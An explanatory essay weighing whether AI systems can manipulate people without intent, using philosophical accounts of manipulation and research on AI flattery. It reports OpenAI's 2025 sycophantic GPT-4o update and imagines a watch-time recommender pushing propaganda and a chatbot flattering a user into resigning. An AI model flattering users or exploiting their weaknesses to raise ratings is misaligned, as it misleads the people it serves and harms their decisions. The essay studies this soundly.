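# Can AI systems manipulate people without intending to?

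## What is the dispute about?

Manipulation is influencing what a person believes, feels or chooses without using force or rational persuasion, in a way people usually find objectionable. In familiar cases, the manipulator is a person who plans the effect. AI systems now choose videos for people and answer their questions about marriage and medicine, and some of what these systems do looks like manipulation too. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it counts as manipulation, because the developers often did not plan the effect and the systems may not intend anything.

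The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson set out the problem with a hypothetical case in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). An engineer at Instagram builds a system to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. Interest is hard to measure, so the engineer instead measures how long users watch a video before scrolling on and how often they click on an advertisement. After some training, the system does very well on both measures by showing Americans of all political views far-right propaganda that urges insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos and others find them repulsive but can't look away, so both groups keep watching and clicking. The engineer had no idea this would happen.

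The engineer wasn't trying to manipulate the viewers, and the company may not have been either. The recommender is software that ranks videos, and Pepp and colleagues grant that algorithms don't seem to have intentions. So perhaps nobody manipulated any of the viewers, even those who hated the videos and watched them anyway, who seem the clearest cases of manipulation. If so, we need another description of what happened to the viewers.

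A chatbot can raise the same question. A firm might put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every reply and train its chatbot to produce more of the replies that users approve. People like to hear that their business plan is brilliant or that a quarrel was the other person's fault, so the chatbot learns to flatter them, although nobody at the firm asked for flattery. Some users then act on what it tells them.

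Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". In the company's early assessment, several changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. One was the addition of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company designed the chatbot to be useful and supportive, and that such qualities "can have unintended side effects".

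Not everyone believed OpenAI's account. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects what ChatGPT's users wrote about the flattery. Some called it a by-product of training, but many thought the company had engineered it to keep people engaged and subscribing.

### Between argument and force

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) starts with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He could offer her reasons that she can weigh for herself, which is rational persuasion. He could also use force or threats. The philosopher Allen Wood defines coercion by threat as leaving a person only one acceptable option. If reasons fail and Irving won't use threats, he can still make Tonya feel guilty, play up something she fears, nag her, or make her doubt her own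 judgement until she relies on his. People ordinarily call tactics like these manipulation.

Not every influence that falls between argument and force is manipulation. Graphic images of what smoking does to the body work on smokers' feelings, often without telling them anything new, but they are not obviously manipulative. Neither is dressing up for a job interview. Philosophers have variously proposed that manipulation bypasses or damages a person's reasoning, tricks them, or puts them under pressure short of coercion, but none of these accounts is generally accepted. Manipulation also isn't always wrong, all things considered. Most people would want an interrogator to manipulate someone who had hidden a bomb in a city.

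*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also describes secrecy as a probable precondition for manipulation. On this view, a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, which seems manipulative even though everyone in the house knows what is going on.

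The video recommender falls clearly between coercion and rational persuasion, because users can scroll on at any time and it gives them no reason to keep watching. The flattering chatbot is harder to classify. Its replies may combine praise with arguments, some of which are sound, so its influence may be partly rational persuasion.

### Three things called "intent"

The question whether a machine "has intent" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

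One question is whether the system has states that are about something, as a map of Lyon is about Lyon. Philosophers call this property intentionality, though it has little to do with doing things on purpose. The video recommender may well have it in a thin sense, because it contains estimates of how long a given user will stay with a given video. But a map is about something without having any aims, so intentionality alone could hardly make the recommender a manipulator.

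Another question is whether the system aims at an outcome, meaning that one of its states guides its behaviour towards that outcome. The nagging teenager aims to get a phone. Carroll and colleagues propose treating an AI system as intending a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that they are making no claim about the system's mind or moral status. They also distinguish intent from incentive. An incentive exists when a behaviour would raise the system's reward in training, even if the system never learns that behaviour.

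The last and most demanding test is whether the system aims to manipulate as such, meaning to lead someone astray or get around her judgement. Iago has this aim towards Othello. The teenager probably doesn't, and may be sincerely surprised to be called manipulative.

Definitions of manipulation differ in how much intention they require. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish a general requirement, that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them, from a specific one, that the manipulator must have an intention with a particular content. Robert Noggle's 1996 account sets a specific requirement, that manipulators intend their victims to violate some norm for belief, desire or emotion. Evidence that a system meets a weak requirement may not show that it meets a strong one. For example, evidence that a chatbot keeps track of its user's mood would show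 that it has states about the user, but not that it aims at the user's approval. Even a chatbot that did aim at approval might have no aim of misleading anyone.

### Tool or manipulator

Much writing on online manipulation is about people who use machines to manipulate others. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. On this view, the technology is a tool. If a campaign manager uses software to find anxious voters and then feeds their anxiety, she is the one manipulating them, though the software may make her more effective. Jongepier and Klenk note that if only beings with intentions can manipulate, a machine can never be more than a tool for manipulation.

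Carroll and colleagues set such uses aside and ask about manipulation by the system itself that no human intended. The video recommender is meant to be an example. The engineer aims to find videos that people already want to see, and the propaganda serves a different purpose, so the story about the campaign manager doesn't apply.

The same software can move from one category to the other. Suppose the company discovers what the recommender is doing and leaves it running for the revenue. The recommender now looks much more like a tool the company is using. The dispute among ChatGPT's users was partly about which category the flattery belonged to.

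### How training can produce what nobody planned

A language model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers. The first two stages of training teach it by imitation. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. The model can then continue almost any text in the manner of the people who write such texts. In the second, developers train it on a smaller collection of requests paired with good replies, which teaches it to answer like an assistant.

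Training by reward comes later. As OpenAI describes its procedure, developers give the model a prompt, have it write replies, rate them, and update the model so that replies like the higher-rated ones become more likely. The rating can combine many signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The resulting score is called the "reward", though the model need not want it or feel anything when it gets it. The hypothetical recommender learns the same way, with watch time and clicks as the score.

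Carroll and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate text and training it on reward can both lead to manipulation without a plan. Novels and web pages are full of people manipulating each other, and a model that learns to imitate this text can pick up the technique. Reward can also favour manipulation if it raises the score. A recommender might draw users into a long video series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it. A chatbot might learn to sound authoritative when it is wrong, because the people rating its answers mistake confidence for accuracy.

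Researchers don't yet know how much of real chatbots' flattery comes from each kind of training, but training on users' thumbs-up ratings is too simple a general explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training, using three tests that covered factual questions, matters of opinion and personal advice. Before any training on preferences between answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. But the models were small and their preference training used fixed sets of paired answers, so the result doesn't show that training on live ratings from a product's users is harmless.

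In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that two sycophantic behaviours appear at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt claimed was right. These models mostly did not drop a correct answer when the user objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), but that behaviour appeared in every model with later training.

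Different groups of people also reward different answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied which of two chatbot answers people preferred, particularly when the user had made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer was chosen slightly more often. The chatbot in the example is therefore possible, but a real one would probably have learned some of its agreeableness before any user pressed a button.

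### The possible answers

Several answers to the puzzle are on offer. They disagree about what has to be present for an influence to count as manipulation:

- An intention or motive of the right kind, conscious or not. If neither the engineer nor the recommender had one, nobody manipulated the viewers, though something that resembles manipulation may have happened to them.
- A certain effect on the person, such as getting around her reasoning, whatever lies behind it. The recommender then manipulates. The worry is that too much else does as well: a stranger who happens to look like your former partner can set off a craving for drink without manipulating you.
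- Indifference. Michael Klenk holds that influence is manipulative when its method was not chosen to reveal reasons to the person influenced.
- A function. Pepp and colleagues add to the effect on reasoning a condition that this effect must help explain why the behaviour is there.
- An incentive, meaning that the training set-up rewarded influence of this kind. Carroll and colleagues treat incentives as one dimension of manipulation beside intent, covertness and harm, and do not think an incentive is sufficient alone.

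One could also accept that manipulation requires an intention and argue that some AI systems have one, either in their own right or through the characters they play.

The dispute most obviously matters for blame, but calling a system a manipulator does not settle who is responsible. Pepp and colleagues call the recommender system the manipulator and still hold that companies must take precautions before releasing such systems. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers. Explanations of what causes the behavior can also affect who gets blamed. Yang and colleagues observe that tracing flattery to users' preferences directs attention away from the developers, who chose the training data and tend to profit when a flattering model keeps people talking.

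For regulators, a rule that requires proof of intent may not apply to anyone in the recommender case, while a rule against manipulative effects could cover even firms that took every reasonable care. Engineers must similarly decide whether to look for the problem in a system's effects, incentives or intentions. They need to study what happens to users if the problem is the effect. If it is the incentive, they can change what training rewards, for instance by no longer scoring a recommender on watch time. To find an intention, they would have to examine the system's own planning, and Carroll and colleagues reported in 2023 that researchers had not agreed on how to measure intent.

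## Why do many philosophers hold that manipulation requires an intention?

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) describes Alice, who is at home scrolling through photographs of her friends at parties and feeling that her own evenings are increasingly dull. Her friend Brandon messages to ask whether she wants to go to a concert, and she says yes, though her state of mind is far from ideal for making decisions. The invitation may have worked partly because Alice was feeling insecure, but Brandon didn't know that, and hardly anyone would say he manipulated her.

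If any influence that makes someone decide badly were manipulation, Brandon would be a manipulator. Graff thinks cases like this are a good reason to require some mental state in the manipulator, and he finds such a requirement in most work on online manipulation. General definitions often include it too. Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the phrase "intentionally interfering" with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Philosophers who accept the requirement still disagree about what the manipulator has to intend, and how consciously.

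### What must the manipulator intend?

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives one of the most demanding answers. Noggle starts by observing that the usual examples of manipulation have little in common. Iago deceives Othello with false evidence of his wife's infidelity, but Satan tells the fasting Christ only what he already knows, that he could turn the stones into bread. A man sulks until his friend gives in. According to an old story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway.

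Noggle argues that manipulators try to lead someone astray. He compares the victim's beliefs, desires and emotions to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to what she is deciding. Her strongest desire should be for whatever she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's levers away from these settings. Suppose Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up possible layoffs at Jill's firm because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Even if the layoffs are a real danger, Jack acts manipulatively, because he wants something irrelevant to influence her decision.

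The relevant settings are those the manipulator believes are right for that person. Noggle compares this to lying. Someone who asserts what he thinks is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Similarly, someone who tries to make you angrier than he thinks you should be acts manipulatively, even if your anger is entirely justified.

This picture doesn't fit nagging and peer pressure well, since they can wear a person down without giving her a false belief or a misplaced feeling. In his book *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle proposes the Mistake Account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, pressure is manipulative when it works by getting the target to act against her own better judgement. Acting this way is a mistake, just as adopting a false belief is, so pressure and trickery both work by inducing mistakes. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation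 Theories* (2024) describes a 2020 version of Noggle's theory in which manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake. The intention matters because people can also cause each other's mistakes by accident, as Brandon may have done.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk doubts that manipulators must aim to make people reason badly. In one of his examples, Mark, a horrible cook, threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats the lunch he made. Mark wants her to eat, and needn't care whether she decides well or badly. She may not even be deciding badly, since eating one bad lunch may be the sensible response to such a threat. Klenk also describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it. That example is less convincing, because the voters heard good arguments and one could call the politician just a hypocrite. But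 Mark does seem manipulative, and so does a teenager who nags for a phone without wishing to spoil anyone's reasoning.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require a different intention. On their view, as Graff points out, a manipulator has to hide the influence on purpose. The manipulator needn't think that the victim will end up with a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. For example, a supermarket manager might play slow music because he likes it, and his customers might linger in the aisles without noticing why. On this view, he manipulates them only if he intends the influence to go unnoticed.

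Marcia Baron (2014), in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation*, sets a weaker requirement. *Mens rea* is the criminal-law term for the guilty state of mind that a crime requires. For Baron, a manipulator intends to get another person to do something and has too little concern for her as an agent, someone who makes up her own mind. He needn't intend to mislead her or hide anything, so Mark easily meets the requirement. According to Graff, Baron also allows the intent to be subconscious.

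In earlier work, from 2003, Baron treated manipulativeness as the vice of steering other people too much or in the wrong ways. The opposite extreme is steering them too little, as when a host won't stop a drunk guest from driving home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who keeps offering rational arguments after being asked to stop also steers too much, but isn't manipulating anyone. Too little respect for another person's decisions therefore isn't enough to explain manipulativeness, and the method of influence must matter too.

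Some philosophers don't think manipulation requires an intention. In a 2025 book discussed in the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen treats the intention to operate someone like a mechanism as one of several marks of manipulation, none of them necessary. Allen Wood allows that manipulation can occur without a manipulator.

### What does an intention explain?

Brandon's case shows why one might want to separate manipulation from accident. Noggle adds that the same technique can be manipulative in one case and not in another. Skinner's students used conditioning to manipulate him, but a psychologist who uses it to help a patient want what he already thinks he should do is giving therapy. A vivid description of starving children can be an attempt to exploit your feelings or an honest attempt to make you give their suffering its proper weight. A list of methods therefore cannot define manipulation. Noggle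 concludes that the difference between manipulation and other influence lies in the direction in which the influencer intends to move you.

One could resist that last step, because a successful therapist also in fact leaves the patient closer to the ideal. Perhaps whether an influence is manipulative depends on where people end up, not on anyone's intentions. But failed attempts are harder to explain this way. Satan was surely being manipulative when he tempted Christ to break his fast, even though Christ kept it. Noggle takes acting manipulatively, rather than being manipulated, as the basic notion, and it seems hard to explain acting manipulatively without some intention. This doesn't show that a person can be manipulated only when somebody has acted manipulatively. The video recommender might be a case where people are manipulated although nobody has acted manipulatively.

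An intention also helps to explain why manipulation hurts. Suppose Alice found out that Brandon had known about her evening and had timed his message to catch her at her lowest. The concert and her reasons for going would be the same, but she would probably feel used. According to Noggle, a manipulator tries to thwart aims that a person has as a rational and moral being, such as believing what is true, and so treats her as less than a person. Graff reports Baron's view that the manipulator fails to see others as rational beings who can make their own decisions.

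Kind manipulation can be objectionable for the same reason. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the French film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly engineers a love affair and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile. Amélie means well and most of the results are happy, but the essay argues that the people she manipulated would have a fair complaint against her if they found out. That complaint would be hard to explain by looking only at whether they were better or worse off afterwards.

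Noggle also argues on practical grounds that a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are breaking it. Someone may be wrong about what is true or what feelings suit your situation, but she knows what she thinks about these things. So on his definition, the person who acts can always tell whether her act is manipulative.

Outsiders are much worse placed than the manipulator to tell whether an act is manipulative. To find out whether Smith is manipulating Jones by making him angry, you'd need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle infers that societies would do better to encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulation than to punish it, which is awkward for anyone who wants to regulate companies.

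The argument from ordinary speech is weaker than it first appears. "I didn't mean to" sounds like an answer to the charge of manipulation, as it does to the charge of lying. But on Noggle's version, a racist who stirs up fears that he sincerely thinks reasonable isn't manipulating anyone. Neither is an advertiser who believes his own advertisements, or a child who sulks because she thinks her wishes matter more than other people's. Noggle accepts all three conclusions and says that such people may be guilty of something else, which in the racist's case may be worse. Gillian Brock put the sincere advertiser to him as a counterexample, and many parents would call the sulking child manipulative too.

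### Joan and Neal

Kate Manne (2014), in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*, gives examples of people who seem manipulative without consciously aiming to be. Joan gives lavish gifts to relatives who have neglected her, which makes them ashamed, though she doesn't consciously aim to shame them. Neal tries not to manipulate people but does it anyway.

If Joan manipulates her relatives, then either manipulation needs no intention or the intention needn't be conscious. Many defenders of the requirement could accept the second option. Joan may want her relatives to feel ashamed but never have admitted it to herself. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* argues along these lines that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that people can do things intentionally without fully deliberating about them or understanding exactly what they are doing. Neal would then have two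 motives, a conscious one to leave people free and another that overrides it.

This defense creates a problem for Noggle, who wanted a definition on which the manipulator can always tell what she is doing, because Joan can't tell. If her hidden motive counts, examining your own intentions won't reliably show whether you are breaking the rule, and his practical argument is much weaker.

Joan can't report a motive she doesn't know about, so her friends would have to infer it from what she does. Suppose they noticed that the gifts grew after a missed birthday and stopped once a nephew began to visit. That would be good evidence that she was after something, because her behaviour would be adjusting to its effect on other people. But the recommender's choices also adjusted to their effects, because its training favoured whatever kept viewers watching. If an unconscious motive is only a pattern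 like this, the recommender has one, and the intent requirement no longer excludes machines.

Defenders of the intention requirement can ask for more than a pattern of behaviour before attributing an intention. Joan has other wishes and beliefs. She may be hurt or miss her family, and if a friend pointed out the effect of her gifts, she might be embarrassed and recognise her motive. We attribute the hidden motive to her because it helps explain her behaviour and fits everything else we know about her. A recommender has estimates of watch time but no comparable set of wishes, beliefs and feelings. A chatbot is a harder case, because it can discuss its own replies and give reasons for them, though those reasons may not be what produced the replies.

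Counting unconscious motives as intentions can probably save the intention requirement in human cases without every machine that learns from results also meeting it. But the requirement's defenders need to explain what makes a motive more than behaviour that adapts to its effects. A definition that simply says "conscious or not" doesn't explain this, and whether machines meet the requirement depends on it.

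### The recommender and the chatbot

On Noggle's version, nobody manipulated the recommender's viewers. The engineer wanted to show people videos that would interest them, and the software has no view about how angry or frightened a viewer ought to be. The flattering chatbot probably didn't manipulate anyone either. To manipulate a user by praising a business plan, it would have to rate the plan lower than its praise implies and try to make the user rate it higher. Praise based on an honest misjudgement wouldn't count, if a chatbot can be honest at all. The firm would count as manipulating users if it had wanted the chatbot to flatter them so that they kept subscribing, as some ChatGPT users suspected of OpenAI.

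Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's version, too, the recommender doesn't manipulate viewers, even though they can't see why it picked a particular video. Companies usually keep their ranking methods secret, as Graff notes, but a firm that does so to keep them from competitors isn't hiding them in order to influence its users. Users can see the chatbot's praise. They may not know why they are getting so much of it, but nobody set out to hide the reason from them.

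Someone is more likely to meet Baron's version of the condition. The company presumably intends people to keep watching and to click on advertisements. If it gave no thought to how the software would get them to do so, one could say it had too little concern for its users as agents. The chatbot's maker is in a similar position if it collected thumbs-up ratings to keep people talking. If it only wanted to learn which answers were useful, it may not have been trying to get users to do anything, in which case it doesn't meet Baron's condition.

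Automation can make even a general intention hard to find. Cardiff University describes websites that test two designs on their visitors and automatically adopt the more effective one. A designer who only wanted a "good" site can end up with one that exploits its users. Many people would call the result manipulative, although the designer may not have known which design won or why.

Graff doubts that looking to the company as a whole will help. Most philosophers who have analysed group intentions trace them back to individuals, and everyone at a company may be able to truthfully deny having intended the outcome. Official statements are poor evidence because companies control them carefully. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen found a manipulative *mens rea* in Google's advice that app makers who want more revenue should "consider multiple monetization models". Graff answers that the advice doesn't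 mention any particular way of influencing people. This is a good answer if manipulation requires an intention to mislead, but a weaker one against Baron, for whom a general aim of getting people to spend money might be enough if it came with too little concern for them as agents.

The remaining possibility is that the software itself has the intention. Graff thinks critics of social media shouldn't base their case on the claim that algorithms have intentions, because that claim is too disputed. He focuses instead on the risk that online influence poses to users' autonomy.

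## Is a bad effect on someone's reasoning enough?

Even if nobody in the recommender case had the right kind of intention, some viewers kept watching videos they hated. Several philosophers define manipulation, or something close to it, by such effects. On these accounts, it doesn't matter whether the influence came from a person, a company or a piece of software.

On an effect-based account, "manipulate" is a word like "bump". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is travelling to a job interview in a packed subway car where everyone keeps bumping into everyone else, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The example appears there to show that although some accidental influence on people is unavoidable, this doesn't make it acceptable to influence them that way on purpose. But it also shows that people can bump each other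 without meaning to, as the other passengers did. Whether you bumped someone depends on what happened to him, and your intention matters only to how much he can blame you.

### Falling short of an ideal

In her 2012 workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Anne Barnhill tests definitions of manipulation against pairs of similar cases. In one case, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil and her father thinks she should save her money. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the other, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father tells her all weekend that what she did was wrong, until she feels so guilty that she returns it. Barnhill thinks he manipulates her only in the holiday case. Noggle's account can explain the difference, because guilt is appropriate for embezzling but not for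 going on holiday.

But Barnhill thinks that Noggle's account covers too much. She imagines President George W. Bush wondering whether to approve torture and invade Iraq. In one version, Dick Cheney flatters him as a man who makes tough decisions that others lack the courage for. Bush approves because he is insecure and needs to see himself as tough. In another, Karl Rove tells him that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and he approves for that reason. A president who invades a country to win an election falls far short of the ideals for desires, but Barnhill doesn't think Rove manipulated Bush, because he appealed to Bush's self-interest and didn't exploit a weakness as Cheney did.

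Barnhill therefore adds a condition about self-interest. On her account, manipulation is directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that typically aren't in the person's self-interest or probably aren't in the present context. The word "typically" allows for kind manipulation, as in another of her cases, where a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient so that he takes his heart medicine. The flirting still counts as manipulation, even though the medicine is good for him, because being swayed by flirting usually isn't in a person's self-interest.

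The account doesn't cover everything that people call manipulation. Suppose your partner wants to go camping and you don't. Your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and you give in because you don't want to disappoint them. Giving in may well be the right response once they have cheered. Barnhill calls this manipulating a situation rather than a person, and sets it aside. Mark, the cook who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his lunch, is probably another example.

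The 2012 draft isn't really effect-based. It says that manipulators influence people "intentionally", and it judges the victim by the manipulator's own ideals for her, as Noggle does. The definition Barnhill published in 2014 leaves out "intentionally", and she takes no position on whether manipulation requires intent. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, still place her view close to Noggle's.

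Making Barnhill's account effect-based requires dropping the intention. It also requires dropping the reliance on the manipulator's ideals, since a recommender has no ideals for its viewers. The revised account fits both of the main examples fairly well. Viewers who can't look away from videos that repel them have a desire that conflicts with what they think they have most reason to do, and they lose hours to it. The flattering chatbot affects its users in roughly the way Cheney affected Bush.

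### Manipulation without a manipulator

Allen Wood is more willing to accept that manipulation can happen without intentions. He thinks that manipulation circumvents or subverts people's rational decision-making, and that advertising and the market can do this without a manipulator. For example, someone might come to want a bigger car after seeing thousands of advertisements from competing firms, none of which made much difference on its own.

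Baron replies that the advertisers are the manipulators in advertising. This seems right about a campaign that a team designed to make people feel inadequate. It is less convincing about the combined effect of many campaigns, which no advertiser planned, and it hardly applies to the recommender, whose engineer only wanted to show people interesting videos.

Wood and Baron would also need different evidence from each other to decide whether advertising manipulates. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to a man assailed by demons, who give him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Michael Phillips argued in 1997, from a large body of empirical research, that critics like Galbraith vastly overestimate how much advertising influences people. Phillips's evidence directly helps show how much advertising manipulates people if manipulation is an effect.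 But if manipulation means trying to move people with too little concern for them as agents, a cynical campaign could be manipulative even if nobody bought anything.

It is hard for Wood to say how much of a person's reasoning an influence must bypass to count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it must bypass reasoning completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and nagging don't count, because the victim can still think. But if it only has to work partly by other means, too much counts. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp defined psychological manipulation as influencing a person through mental processes other than those involved in understanding. Barnhill objects that this would include asking someone on a date in a cute, flirtatious way.

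### What the person would endorse

Christian Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) proposes a test that needs neither a list of ideals nor a theory of how reasoning works. The test applies to statements by AI systems, meaning any language they produce, of any length. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person it addresses further from what she would endorse doing under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under the same conditions.

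A person is in semi-ideal conditions when two things are true:

- Someone has presented her with all the available information that is relevant to the choice. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet.
- She has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult the choice is.

These conditions are much less demanding than the ideal ones philosophers often imagine. The person has seen the public records but may reason badly or have drawn the wrong conclusions from them. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put real people into something like them and find out what they think. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational version of someone would choose, so a test that relied on that choice would depend on somebody else's opinion of what is rational.

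Tarsney's test relies on the judgement of the person being influenced, because he doesn't want AI systems to treat people paternalistically. If a statement were deceptive only when it led people away from the truth, a chatbot could hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines to make people believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe, without counting as deceptive. Similarly, if manipulation had to lead people towards harmful choices, a chatbot could exaggerate how quickly exercise improves health without counting as manipulative. Tarsney thinks that under these definitions, developers and regulators would end up deciding what everyone should believe and value.

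Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that your landlord has to pay for a repair, and with all the information and enough time you would say 70 per cent. A reply that lowers your estimate to 40 per cent is deceptive because it moves you further from 70. A reply that raises it to 95 per cent is also deceptive, because you are now 25 points away instead of 20. For choices, Tarsney compares what the person does with what she would have done if the AI had said nothing. The AI's statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something that she would consider worse from the semi-ideal position.

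### Why hold AI to a stricter standard?

Tarsney admits that his definitions cover behaviour we wouldn't ordinarily call deceptive or manipulative in a person. He uses them anyway, partly because applying the ordinary concepts requires knowing about mental states. It is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions at all, and even if they do, it is hard to tell which ones. We can't always rely on the intentions of the people using the system instead. A political campaign might have a language model write a separate message to every voter, and some of the messages might be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing.

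Another reason is that people put up with a good deal of mild deception from each other. A lawyer says she is confident that her client is innocent when she isn't. A car manufacturer mentions that its car won a safety award and leaves out that a competitor's car won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks we can safely tolerate this because we expect it and because people are roughly equal in intelligence and skill with words, which limits how far they can take advantage of each other.

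AI may change both of these things. A model can write to millions of people individually, and future models may be able to persuade people very effectively without breaking ordinary standards of honesty. People may also trust these models too much to notice. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that one could easily send him past particular restaurants. He also cites *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues, which suggests that AI systems could consistently meet higher standards than people do, and that checking whether they do might take far fewer resources.

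These are good reasons for a strict rule, but they don't show that "manipulation" means what Tarsney says it does. A country can set a lower alcohol limit for bus drivers than for other drivers without thinking that bus drivers get drunk more easily.

### Testing a chatbot's reply

Suppose Priya works in a bank and has enough savings to live on for a year. She tells a chatbot that she is thinking of resigning to open a candle shop. It replies that the idea is inspired, that her passion comes through, and that many successful founders ignored people who doubted them. She then resigns. If she hadn't asked, she would have kept her job and sold candles at a weekend market.

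To apply Tarsney's test, we imagine a Priya who has seen all the public information on how often such shops fail, what they pay in rent and what people spend on candles, and has had a few weeks to think about it. We then ask her what the actual Priya, with a year of savings and limited knowledge, should have done. If she thinks keeping the job would have been better, and the reply tended to push the actual Priya towards resigning, the reply was manipulative. It can be manipulative even if everything in it was true, and we don't need to know what the chatbot or its developer was aiming at.

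The test is based on what the better-informed Priya would endorse, not what she would do herself, because the two can differ. She already knows about rents, so she wouldn't bother to see an accountant, but she might well think the actual Priya should have seen one.

If the better-informed Priya still thinks that resigning was right, the reply wasn't manipulative, even if all her friends correctly think she is making a terrible mistake. If we extend the test from statements to the recommender's videos, a viewer counts as manipulated if he would wish on reflection that he had put his phone down, but not if he would be glad he had watched the propaganda. Tarsney could accept this to avoid being paternalistic.

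Kind manipulation is more of a problem for Tarsney's test. Tarsney says that what matters is whether an AI leads people to beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection, not how it gets them there. The patient with the heart condition would presumably endorse taking his medicine if he had all the information, so the test wouldn't count it as manipulation if a chatbot flirted him into taking it. But the people Amélie secretly steered had something to complain about even when they were happy with the result. Wood's account can explain their complaint, because it concerns how the influence works as well as what the person ends up believing or choosing.

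Influence that builds up over time is also a problem for Tarsney's test. If a chatbot had flattered Priya every day for a year, she might have become so sure of herself that no amount of information would make her doubt the shop. She would then endorse resigning even under semi-ideal conditions, and the chatbot's latest reply would pass the test. We could instead ask what Priya would have endorsed before the year of flattery, but people's values also change for good reasons, and she may no longer care about what she wanted then.

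### Honest mistakes

An AI system can give honest advice that turns out badly. Suppose a chatbot tells you to take the train to the airport because it is usually faster than the bus, but the train breaks down and you miss your flight. The advice wasn't manipulative on Tarsney's account, because nobody could have known about the breakdown and you would have endorsed taking the train if you'd had all the available information.

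It's different if the chatbot is wrong about something people could have known. Suppose it tells you a museum is open on Mondays because it relied on an old web page, and the museum's own site says otherwise. You travel across the city and find the door locked. With all the available information, you would have stayed at home, so the answer was both deceptive and manipulative with respect to your trip. This would be true even if the chatbot had been very careful and happened to find the wrong page.

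The words "tends to" rule out some accidents. If an answer is clear and you misread it because you are tired, it probably doesn't tend to mislead you. The words also help effect-based accounts with failed attempts, which looked like a problem for them, because a reply can tend to lead someone astray even if she resists it. But they don't rule out all honest mistakes, since a false answer about opening hours tends to mislead anyone who believes it.

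Most people would call the museum answer wrong, or perhaps misleading, but not manipulative. Tarsney uses "misleading" to cover both deception and manipulation, and that word fits his definitions better than "deception" or "manipulation" does. His definitions also remove a distinction he seems to want. He says that hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something made up, is a problem with what models are capable of, while deception and manipulation are problems of alignment, that is, of getting AI systems to act as people want. But under his definitions, a hallucination that leads someone to a false belief is deception.

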